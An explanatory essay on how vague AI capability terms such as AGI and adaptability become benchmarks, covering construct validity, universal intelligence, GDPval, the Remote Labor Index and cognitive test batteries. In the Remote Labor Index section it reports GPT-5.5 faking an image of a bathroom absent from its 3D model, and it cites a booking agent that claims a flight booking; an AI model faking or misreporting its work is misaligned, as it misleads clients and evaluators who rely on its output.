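# How general intelligence, adaptability and other vague AI capability terms are turned into benchmarks

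## What it takes to turn a word into a measurement

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring what a system does on them. Researchers use benchmarks to compare systems and track progress. It is easy to test whether a program can multiply ten-digit numbers by giving it a few hundred problems and checking the answers. But terms such as "generally intelligent", "superhuman", "adaptable" and "world model" come with no obvious test, and two people who have watched the same behaviour can disagree about whether a term applies.

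The usual meanings are roughly these. General intelligence is the ability to handle a wide range of mental tasks about as well as people do, including tasks that nobody prepared the system for. Superhuman performance is better than people's, though speakers differ on whether "people" means typical adults, experts or the best person alive. Adaptability is the ability to change behaviour and improve in new circumstances; *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) defines "learning and adaptation" in nearly the same words. A world model is an internal representation of how an environment works, which a system can use to predict the results of its actions.

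A world model is harder to test for than the other properties because it is inside the system. Lassiter and Bent describe an old division between deliberative agents, which hold a representation of their surroundings and reason over it, and reactive agents, which only follow rules of the form "in this condition, do that". Both kinds could act identically in a situation the designers foresaw.

### Where "AGI" came from

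Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, coined the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races. He used it for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace a human mind in nearly any phase of "industrial or military operations". His examples included running a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane and planning a battle. The systems did not have to be conscious.

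*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, and *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (Kahn, 2026) both quote his definition without "industrial or military". Those are the most useful words in the definition for measurement because they limit which tasks count.

Gubrud's paper attracted little notice, and the term caught on independently of it. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on systems with broad abilities, provisionally titled "Real AI". Goertzel thought that title too controversial and asked friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, dates the suggestion to "2002 or so"; Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, give 2001.

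The new name, "artificial general intelligence", drew a contrast with programs such as Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov but could only play chess. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the name as an attempt to get back to the field's original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, took it as a put-down of everyone with narrower aims.

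Goertzel never thought the term was precise. He wrote that no real system is totally general and that hardly anyone has a clear idea of what intelligence means. Legg and Marcus Hutter had collected more than seventy definitions of it. The book's definition required a "reasonable degree" of self-understanding and the ability to solve a variety of complex problems, including problems unknown to the system when its makers built it. Kahn points out that this leaves open what degree is reasonable and which problems count. Legg's more recent wording, an agent that "can do the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do", similarly doesn't specify which things or which people. Economic definitions, such as OpenAI's "most economically valuable work", instead require deciding which work has value.

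### One system, three verdicts

Suppose a company releases a system and three groups set out to check whether it is generally intelligent. (The system and all its numbers are invented.)

The first group sets 2,000 exam questions in fifty subjects, from chemistry to contract law. The system gets 91 per cent right and a sample of university graduates gets 74. The group reports that the system has general intelligence above the human level.

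The second group tests ten mental abilities and requires a system to beat the median adult on every one. The system does so on nine. On learning from experience, it outscores only 15 per cent of adults, so the group reports that the system is close but does not yet qualify.

The third group uses simple computer games without instructions and counts how many button presses a player needs to work each one out. The median adult needs 120 and the system needs 600, so this group thinks the system falls far short.

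Each group's test is fair for its purpose. Exams in fifty subjects measure breadth, scores on ten abilities reveal gaps, and the games show how the system handles tasks it wasn't prepared for. The groups disagree about what "general" should mean, so more data of the same kind would not settle the matter. The verdict can also change with how the same scores are combined. The second group required every ability score to clear the median and failed the system, but someone who averaged the ten scores instead might well pass it.

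### Is a concept anything more than its test?

A construct is the property that testers want to measure, such as adaptability, as distinct from the score their test gives. An operationalisation is a rule that specifies which observations count as a given amount of the construct. The three groups use the same name for their construct but operationalise it differently. Construct validity is how well a score supports the claim people make about the construct.

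The physicist Percy Bridgman would have thought the three groups' argument pointless. At Harvard he created pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before him. Existing gauges broke down at those pressures, so he had to devise new ways to measure them. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) he wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations", and the doctrine that grew out of this is called operationalism.

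Bridgman's main example was length. People measure a table with a ruler, but they find the distance to the moon from the travel time of light, and distances between stars take much longer chains of inference. Bridgman held that, strictly speaking, these are different concepts, but that scientists may keep one name for them if the methods give the same numbers wherever both apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) recounts that psychologists took up the idea enthusiastically. Edward Tolman, who studied rats, operationalised hunger as the time since the last feeding.

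On this view, the three groups measured three things and should use three names. That is still decent practical advice, but it has serious problems as a theory of meaning. The philosopher Donald Gillies argued that if the test defines the concept, every test is automatically valid, and nobody can ask whether a test of intelligence is a good one. Carl Hempel objected that science would end up with endless concepts, one for each procedure. Bridgman later conceded that his remark about meaning went too far when read out of context.

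Most later work builds on the reply that the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl gave in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They use "construct" to mean a trait or state that psychologists suppose people have and expect to show up in test results. For example, a researcher who thinks of hunger as a need of the body's tissues will not treat it as the same thing as hours since feeding, because an animal that has been running needs more food than one that was fed at the same time but has been asleep. A construct gets its meaning from a set of connected laws, which Cronbach and Meehl call a nomological network. These laws relate observations to each other, constructs to observations, and constructs to each other.

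Cronbach and Meehl's best illustration is temperature, which first meant how hot something felt to the touch. Then people found that a column of mercury mostly agreed with touch, that observers agreed with each other when they read it, and that melting points were more regular when measured with it. Later, the kinetic theory explained why mercury expands. By then, people could use a thermometer to correct judgments made by touch, even though agreement with touch had been the first evidence that it worked. Cronbach and Meehl also disagree with Bridgman about when different procedures measure the same quantity. Physicists treat the temperature of the sun and of a gas in a laboratory as one quantity, although no single procedure measures both, because the theory connects them.

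Validity on this account comes in degrees, and Cronbach and Meehl show how to estimate bounds on it. They imagine a test of creativity, defined as independent of knowledge, that correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two scores have in common, so at least 0.40² = 16 per cent of the creativity test's reliable variation has nothing to do with creativity. The test also correlates 0.60 with laboratory problems that seem to require some creativity, which suggests that creativity accounts for at least 0.60² = 36 per cent. Creativity's share is then between 36 and 84 per cent. The lower bound is tentative because the test and the laboratory problems may also have something other than creativity in common.

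It is less clear how well this carries over to AI. Cronbach and Meehl admit that the meaning of a new construct stays loose because it has few established connections, and "adaptability of an AI system" is a very new construct. Their examples are also about people. Even if people who do well on exams also tend to cope with unfamiliar work, the same may not be true of machines. Mitchell similarly argues in Scientific American that a machine may not be able to do what a human with the same exam score can do.

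Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt the social scientists' version of these ideas for AI. They separate the background concept (everything people might mean by a word) from the systematised concept, which is one explicit definition tied to things one can observe. The measuring instrument and the measurements come after that. They complain that AI researchers often jump from the background concept straight to the instrument. Benchmarks of "mathematical reasoning", for instance, start from different ideas of the term. The makers of MATH had problem-solving in mind, while the makers of FrontierMath were thinking of contributions to research. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) repeats the complaint, citing audits of existing benchmarks. Having a systematised concept helps to sort objections. Someone who thinks that exams are the wrong idea of intelligence is attacking the definition,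 and someone who finds errors in the answer key is attacking the instrument.

### Six choices, and a claim that could turn out false

Turning a capability term into a benchmark means choosing the tasks, the scoring rule, the comparison group, the allowed resources, the method of combining scores and the threshold. If any of these is left open, people can rescue a claim later by making the choice that suits the result. Even a careful scheme can leave gaps. Scientific American notes that DeepMind's earlier scale of AGI, which runs from "No AI" to "Superhuman", did not specify which tasks to use, how many tasks make a system general, or how to establish the human level.

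The sentence "this system is adaptable" has none of the six. Here is one way to supply them, again with invented details.

| Choice | Question | Setting for "this system is adaptable" |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | What does the claim cover, and with what weights? | 40 small computer games with unexplained rules, new and unpublished, all with equal weight |
| Scoring rule | What counts as success on one task? | Finishing the game within twice the number of actions that the median person needs |
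| Comparison group | Compared with whom? | 200 adults with at least a secondary education who have never seen the games |
| Allowed resources | With what help? | Screen images only, no internet, one attempt per game, at most $5 of computing per game |
| Method of combining scores | How do 40 results become one? | A count of the games finished in time |
| Threshold | How much is enough? | 30 games |

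The games are new and unpublished because the test needs held-out tasks, which the testers keep from developers and out of training data. A system that has already seen the solutions can score well without adapting to anything. Cronbach and Meehl make a similar point about testing people, that a test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning if coaching raises a pupil's score without improving the pupil's schoolwork.

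A scoring rule can go wrong when it relies on the system's report of its own work. The AI company Anthropic gives the example of a booking agent that ends its session by saying it has booked the flight. The score should depend on whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

Resources include compute, the amount of calculation a system uses. Training compute goes into making the model, and inference compute goes into running the finished model on a task. Testers can often raise a score by using more inference compute, which lets the model reason for longer or make several attempts and keep the best. The $5 limit caps inference compute but not training compute, so the example would treat a model that was cheap to train the same as one that was vastly more expensive to train.

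The harness is the software around a model that supplies its prompts, memory and tools and passes on its actions. The terminology varies. Some people call the same software a "scaffold", and Anthropic also uses "evaluation harness" for the system that runs and grades a test. Hugging Face published *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) because practitioners kept asking each other what they meant.

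The harness, meaning the software around a model, can change what a test measures. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its tools, because that is what people will use. They accept the awkward consequence that a model then seems more intelligent when someone builds better software around it, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator. They also note that tools can spoil a test. For example, if a system can search the internet during a test of its memory for historical events, the test shows only that it can search. They say human participants should at least have the same tools.

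With the six settings in place, the vague sentence becomes a testable prediction that the system will finish at least 30 of 40 unpublished games with unexplained rules, taking at most twice as many actions on each as the median of 200 adults. The system must work from screen images alone and use at most $5 of computing per game.

It is best to fix the settings before anyone sees a result, because afterwards people may be tempted to allow three times the human number of actions, under which the same system might reach 33. Chance also matters if the 40 games stand for all games of their kind. For a system that would finish a share *p* of such games, the standard error of the observed share over *n* games is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.75 and *n* = 40, this is about 0.07, or 2.7 games, so a score of 32 is only weak evidence that the true share is above three quarters.

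Burnell and colleagues consider requiring a system to match the best score in the human sample on every ability. This would be a stronger test than reaching the 99th percentile, but the uncertainty around the highest score in a sample is hard to quantify.

A system that finishes 35 of the 40 games has passed the test, but that doesn't establish that it is adaptable. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists the kinds of evidence that would help show whether it is. The games should cover all of adaptability, not just the part that is easy to score. Scores should correlate with other signs of adaptability, such as how fast the system learns unfamiliar office software, and should not simply reflect something unrelated, such as how quickly it reads a screen.

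Even good evidence of this sort will not persuade people who define the term differently. Cronbach and Meehl describe two psychologists, one who uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another who also includes repressed hostility. The same findings convince the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it does not. Similarly, someone who takes adaptability to mean coping when the rules change partway through a task has little reason to care about results from 40 games whose rules stay the same.

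## Choosing the tasks that "general" covers

A claim that a system is general is usually a claim about its average performance over many tasks, and the average depends on how much each task counts. Suppose system A scores 0.9 on coding and 0.3 on spatial tasks such as reading floor plans, while system B scores 0.6 on both. If coding carries a weight of 0.7 and spatial tasks carry 0.3, A wins:

A: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72

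B: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.60

With the weights reversed, A drops to 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.48, and B wins because it still scores 0.60. If coding has weight *w*, A scores 0.3 + 0.6*w*, so A leads whenever coding gets more than half the weight.

The weights don't always matter. A third system with 0.95 on coding and 0.65 on spatial tasks would beat B under any weights.

A task distribution is the set of tasks a claim covers and the weight of each. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) define a model's generality as its expected score over this distribution. For a finite list of tasks, this is Σ *Q*(*t*) × *f*(*t*), where *Q*(*t*) is the weight of task *t* and *f*(*t*) is the model's score on it, between 0 and 1. They like this definition because it does not require assuming that a hidden trait called intelligence produces the scores.

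They also note that two models can have the same average when one fails on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. So they plot success against difficulty, measure how widely the successes spread along the difficulty scale, and use 1/spread as a second measure of generality. But by their formula, a model that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder gets about 3.5, while a model that solves everything up to difficulty 4 gets about 0.43. The stronger model gets the lower generality score, so the measure only makes sense for models of about equal overall ability.

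### Weighting every computable task by its simplicity

One way to avoid picking tasks by hand is to include all of them. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter did this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They described intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned the description into a formula:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over all environments *μ* in *E*

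Here *π* is the agent, a rule that picks the next action based on everything the agent has seen so far. An environment *μ* takes in actions and returns observations and rewards. *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment.

*K*(*μ*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The weight 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) halves with every extra bit, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. The weighting is a form of Occam's razor and keeps the infinite sum finite.

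Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, reject this definition as infeasible because, they argue, nothing with finite resources can be strong in every computable environment. They treat the definition as a target, but it is a scale on which weak agents also get a score. Even a high score does not require strength in every environment. The weights add up to at most 1, so some finite set of environments carries 99 per cent of the total weight, and an agent that does as well as possible in those will score near the top, though the set could be astronomically large.

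The more serious problem is that nobody can compute the sum. *K*(*μ*) is the length of the shortest program for the environment *μ*, so finding it means ruling out every shorter program, including those that are still running. Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell whether a running program will ever stop. Any program found for the environment puts an upper limit on *K*, but there is no general way to show that it is the shortest.

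The formula also depends on the choice of reference machine, the universal computer that runs the programs, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Any universal machine can imitate another with a translator program. If the translators are 100 bits long, complexities on the two machines differ by at most 100 bits. That difference is small relative to very long programs, but it can change an environment's weight by a factor of up to 2^100, about 10^30.

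A one-bit difference in program length can reverse a ranking. Suppose coding and spatial tasks are the only two environments, and the coding program is one bit shorter on one machine. Coding then gets two thirds of the weight, and A beats B by 0.70 to 0.60. On another machine, the spatial program is one bit shorter, and B wins by 0.60 to 0.50.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter showed how much an agent's universal intelligence score can depend on the reference machine. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had designed to get the highest possible score on a given reference machine. They constructed machines under which AIXI expects any departure from some fixed behaviour to lead to zero reward forever, so it never explores and never finds out otherwise. That agent's score can be close to the minimum when measured with a different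 machine. They also proved that for any computable policy, there is some reference machine on which it scores close to the maximum. Universal intelligence therefore still depends on a choice of tasks, but that choice is made through the reference machine, where it is harder to see.

Legg and Joel Veness made a version that runs on a real computer, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). They fixed a very small programming language as the reference machine and generated random programs in it, with short programs more likely than long ones. Each program serves as an environment. The agent interacts with it for a set number of steps, under a limit on computing time, and the AIQ is the average reward over the sample:

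AIQ(*π*) = (1/*N*) × Σ (average reward of *π* in sampled environment *i*)

Random sampling makes calculating *K* unnecessary because it produces simple environments more often. The ranking of the tested agents, from random choice through standard learning methods to an approximation of AIXI, was roughly what researchers would expect. But the result still depends on the small programming language, and most of the sampled worlds are tiny programs that look nothing like the tasks people want AI to do.

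### What no-free-lunch theorems imply

Another way to include everything is to weight all possible tasks equally. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all search methods that never check the same point twice do equally well when averaged over all possible functions on a finite set of inputs. Similar theorems hold for learning.

For example, a learner might see that the first three of five switches are on and have to predict the other two. There are four possibilities: both on, both off, and two ways of having one of each. If all four count equally, the prediction "both on" gets two, zero, one and one right, an average of one out of two. Every other prediction has the same average. Seeing the first three switches doesn't help, because under equal weighting each remaining switch is as likely to break the pattern as to continue it.

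In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) concludes from such theorems that nobody can define general learning without at least implicitly specifying a task distribution. The conclusion follows because a learner that beats chance needs assumptions about which patterns are likely, and those assumptions suit some distributions better than others.

Goldfeder and colleagues go further and conclude that true generality is impossible. This follows only if "general" means equally weighted over all functions, and hardly anyone means that. Nearly all of those functions are patternless, since fewer than one string of bits in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the string itself. The tasks people care about, by contrast, have many regularities. One learner can therefore beat another on every task anyone will ever meet and still have the same average, because it does worse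 on random noise. The theorems also don't apply to universal intelligence, which gives more weight to simple environments.

Goldfeder and colleagues' second argument is that a system with finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This assumes that work on one task never helps with another, but a person who learns to read can use that skill on many different books.

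Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that people are not general. Magnus Carlsen is the best human chess player, but writing a program that plays far better is not very difficult, so in their view he is good only by human standards. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general with universal intelligence, and that brains can in principle learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time and memory, so they can represent only a tiny fraction of possible functions. That is true, but this fraction counts every function equally, which is the same weighting used in the no-free-lunch argument. They propose dropping the word "general" and measuring how quickly a system adapts to new tasks.

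### Sampling from paid work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most ...". This limits the tasks to paid work, so looking after one's own children doesn't count. The charter doesn't specify whether "most" means most tasks, hours or wages. Goldfeder and colleagues call the definition impossible to assess because the list of tasks keeps growing. Opinion pollsters also deal with changing populations, and they do it by sampling.

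OpenAI's own sample of tasks is GDPval, which Patwardhan and colleagues published in 2025. They started from the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product and picked 44 mostly digital occupations with large total wages. Experienced professionals then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their work, such as drafting a legal brief. Experts in the same occupation compare the AI's result with a professional's without knowing which is which, and the score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. GDPval uses total wages to select occupations but gives each one the same number of tasks, so occupations with smaller wage totals count as much as those with larger ones.

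The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a version called GDPval-AA, which uses an AI judge and produces chess-style ratings. Labellerr's *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5* gives ratings from June 2026 of 1932 for Anthropic's Fable 5, 1890 for its Opus 4.8 and 1769 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On the usual chess scale, Fable 5 should win about 56 per cent of comparisons with Opus 4.8 and 72 per cent with GPT-5.5. The ratings only compare models with each other, so they can't show whether any model meets the charter's standard of outperforming people.

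In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected whole projects from freelancers. They started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, and removed those that a standard test could not handle, leaving 43. They then paid freelancers an average of $41 for each sample of past work, including the client's brief, the input files and the finished product. After several rounds of checking, 240 of the 550 initial projects remained, from 23 of the categories. These projects include 3D modelling, architecture, video and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

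In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, human evaluators compare the AI's product with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. Detailed checklists for each project, the first method tried, were inadequate because a design could meet every item and still look amateurish. *RLI* reports 94.4 per cent agreement between raters when three vote on each product. The main score is the automation rate, the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

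The score has risen quickly:

| Date | System | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus (best at launch) | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Opus 5.5 | about 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July scores are from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The November scores are from Anthropic's published comparisons, as reported in Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026). Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by about one project out of 240, which is too little to be meaningful, but the gap between either of them and Fable 5.2 is far too large to be chance.

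Some of the rise up to July probably came from a better set-up. By then, the spending limit per project had risen from $30 at launch to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and a second AI agent criticised the work until it approved the result or the money ran out. Unscored projects can also shift a score a little. The Decoder reported an earlier figure of 16.1 per cent for Fable 5, based on the 218 projects that evaluators could score before the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed all the others, the figure would have been 14.6 per cent.

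Excluding a type of work also gives it zero weight in the score, and it is hard to tell whether the exclusions raise or lower AI's result. Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end software development, which does not fit their evaluation website, and coding is one of the things AI does best. But they also left out tutoring and other work that requires dealing with people, which might be harder for AI. Freelancers who sell a sample of past work may well choose a good one, which would make the human standard higher than that of an average job.

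Even a fixed set of projects can be counted in different ways. The automation rate gives a $50 logo the same weight as a $10,000 building design, while another of the benchmark's metrics adds up the dollar value of the completed projects. Since the median price is $200, the cheaper half is worth at most $24,000 of the $144,000 total. A system that completed exactly that half would have automated 50 per cent of the projects but at most a sixth of their value. Whether a system meets the charter's definition could therefore depend heavily on whether "most" refers to the number of projects or their value.

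Letting an AI do the grading would be much cheaper. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it on earlier models until its average matched the human one, but it passed far too much work from newer models. It passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's work, while human evaluators passed 6.25 per cent, and 18.8 per cent of Opus 4.8's, while they passed 8.33 per cent. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that was not in its 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D file to catch this. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so I trust the order of the GDPval-AA ratings more than the size of the gaps between them.

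Other samples of paid work give different impressions. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, took more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers. They found that AI improves broadly and continuously, with few sudden jumps in narrow areas. But they only included text tasks that a language model could attempt, which excludes the video and 3D work that fills much of the Remote Labor Index.

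The research group Epoch AI took its tasks from its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent on the grading rubric. A model can earn two thirds of the points on every task without finishing any of them to a professional standard, so this score is not an automation rate. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

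A high score on any of these tests would still fall short of the charter's definition. The tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are well defined and fairly self-contained, as *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out, but in many jobs a large part of the work is finding out what the task is.

### Sampling from games people make

Paid work mostly tests skills that people already have. Games are a natural way to test how well a system copes with something new, since people constantly invent them and expect strangers to pick them up. In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose measuring general intelligence over all the games that people could design for other people, weighted by how likely people are to create and spread them. They argue that universal distributions like Legg and Hutter's would instead put most of the weight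 on games nobody would build or enjoy. They justify using games by arguing that games are miniatures of real activities, and that cultures have kept the ones that train useful skills.

The actual sample is much narrower. It started with 7,500 entries from Apple's App Store charts (the top 100 games in five categories in 15 countries), plus independent games from the Steam store. The researchers kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. An AI model then narrowed these to 100 games that someone can play within a few minutes, that have a numerical score and need no special knowledge, such as the rules of poker.

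Copyright prevents researchers from publishing the original games, and an AI that trained on them could have an unfair advantage. So a language model wrote a new version of each game from a description, and a person played it and asked for fixes. This took about half an hour per game. In a separate study, people rated the copies' mechanics 85.6 out of 100 for similarity to the originals, compared with 16.8 for unrelated games.

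Ying and colleagues had 106 people each play ten random games, for two minutes per game. Seven AI models played the same games. Because the models are slow, the software paused each game every second until the model sent its next moves. The best model's overall score was 8.5 per cent of the human median. The models made almost no progress on 30 to 40 per cent of the games, and they did worst on games that require memory, planning or working out unexplained rules. Slow reactions don't seem to be the main reason for the low scores, since the models did about as badly on puzzles and other games where timing hardly matters. The models were from 2025, such as GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5, so their scores may be a poor guide to how current ones would do.

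The 8.5 per cent also depends on how Ying and colleagues combine the scores. They set the human median on each game to 100, raise any score below 1 to 1, and take the geometric mean. A model that scored 30 on 65 games and zero on the other 35 would get 30^0.65 ≈ 9.1. It would get 4.1 if the lowest allowed score were 0.1 instead of 1, and 19.5 if the scores were simply averaged. The human medians are also based on only about eleven players per game.

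A bigger question is whether these games represent general intelligence. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that short, casual, keyboard-only games cover a small part of the space they care about. Choosing games by popularity also biases the sample towards human perception and motor skills, because people prefer games that are easy to follow and satisfying to control. That bias is acceptable for measuring "human-like" general intelligence, which is their stated aim, but the sample would be a poor basis for claims about intelligence in general.

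### How relative is generality?

Majumdar tries to turn the dependence on tasks into a set of theorems. He treats AGI as a relation, written AGI(*A* | *T*, *μ*, Π, *B*). An agent *A* is an AGI only relative to a family of tasks *T*, a distribution *μ* over them, a performance measure Π and a resource budget *B*. To qualify, it must satisfy nine axioms, which cover breadth, adaptivity, transfer, combining skills, robustness, autonomy, tool use, calibrated confidence and obeying constraints. The breadth axiom is the most important for the argument:

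P(Π(*τ*, *A*; *B*) ≥ *θ*) ≥ 1 − *δ*, for a task *τ* drawn from *μ*

In words, the agent must reach the pass mark *θ* on all but a share *δ* of the tasks, weighted by *μ*.

Majumdar's first theorem is that the same agent can be an AGI under one distribution and not under another. The proof compares a distribution with all its weight on a task the agent does well to one with all its weight on a task the agent does badly. The theorem is correct, but it is mostly a consequence of putting *μ* into the definition. It also doesn't show that the verdict changes for every agent, because an agent that passes every task in the family satisfies the breadth axiom under all distributions. Majumdar's claim that no agent could clear a fixed threshold under every distribution fails for the same reason. He proves that an agent's lowest average over all distributions equals its score on its worst task, so an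 agent meets this strict but meaningful standard if that score clears the threshold.

Majumdar claims that an "arbitrarily small" change in the task distribution can destroy an agent's AGI status, but his proof doesn't support this. It moves a share *η* of the weight onto a task the agent fails, and *η* must be larger than *δ*. Suppose the axiom allows failure on 5 per cent of tasks and the agent fails on 1 per cent. Moving up to 4 per cent of the weight can raise its failure rate to 5 per cent at most, so it still passes. Only an agent already at the limit can lose its AGI status through an arbitrarily small change.

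The theorem on robustness has a similar mistake. The axiom allows small changes to hurt performance on a share *δ* of tasks, but the proof counts any such task as a violation, which is correct only if *δ* is zero.

He also gives a bound on transfer. If an agent adapts using *n* sample tasks, the expected gap between its average score on those tasks and its average over the whole distribution is at most √(2*I*/*n*), where *I* measures how much information about the sample ended up in the agent. With 200 tasks and *I* = 1, the expected gap is at most 0.1. A small *I* keeps the gap small, so good results on the sample are strong evidence about other tasks. Majumdar instead infers that they are weak evidence when *I* is small.

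Majumdar also argues that no finite number of test tasks can settle whether an agent is an AGI for every possible *μ*. This is roughly true near the threshold, since no realistic sample is large enough to distinguish a failure rate of 5 per cent from one of 5.001 per cent. But testers can leave a margin between the failure rates they want to distinguish. To separate agents that fail 1 per cent of tasks from agents that fail 10 per cent, for example, they can draw 100 tasks and pass any agent that fails at most four. They will then misjudge either kind less than 3 per cent of the time.

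The last result uses Rice's theorem, which says that no program can always correctly decide from another program's code whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Majumdar concludes that no procedure can certify AGI from an agent's code, and that an AI which improves itself cannot rely on checking that its successor is an AGI. But Rice's theorem is about programs that may run forever, and his agents have a budget. With a finite list of tasks and a limit on running time, a tester can run the agent on all of them. Even where the theorem applies, it only rules out a method that works for every program. It may still be possible to prove things about a particular program, or to collect strong statistical evidence.

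"General" needs a stated set of tasks, weights, pass mark and budget. Majumdar says that predicting when AGI will arrive is a category error, which is fair when the prediction states none of these. But a prediction that an AI will automate 90 per cent of the Remote Labor Index by the end of 2027, at no more than $150 per project, could be shown to be false.

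## Cognitive test batteries and how their scores are combined

Testers can list the mental abilities that make up general intelligence and test a system on each one, instead of sampling jobs or games. The result is a cognitive profile, which gives a score for each ability, such as memory or reasoning, and compares it with human scores. A profile shows where a system is weak, which an average over tasks can hide.

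The most widely used list of cognitive abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists built by applying factor analysis to decades of human test results. Factor analysis is a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. For example, people who can define rare words usually know a lot of history, but are less reliably good at rotating shapes in their heads. So vocabulary and history belong in one group and shape rotation in another. CHC theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities below those. Nearly all major IQ tests now follow it, at least loosely.

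### Ten domains and one AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. Its test battery covers ten broad abilities from CHC theory. Each is scored out of 10, and the scores are added up, with a total of 100 counting as AGI.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
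|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities with few direct flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a film after watching it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what a user said yesterday | 0 | 0 |
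| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Say which flat pattern can't fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each domain is divided into parts with their own points. In on-the-spot reasoning, induction gets 4 points, deduction and theory of mind (working out what other people know) get 2 each, and planning and adaptation get 1 each. The adaptation test is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a player is told only "right" or "wrong" and has to work out an unstated sorting rule, then notice when the rule changes. GPT-5 got no points for adaptation, but this lowered its total by only one point, even though some people would consider adaptability the core of general intelligence.

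Many of the points depend on pass marks. To earn the 2 points for common sense, a system must score more than 85 per cent on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, and more than 80 per cent on a test of everyday moral judgment. In science, a top mark in one subject of the Advanced Placement exams, which American secondary-school pupils take, earns 1 point, and top marks in two or more subjects earn 2. A 4 out of 6 on the writing section of a graduate admissions test earns all 3 points for writing. How far a system scores above or below a pass mark does not affect its points.

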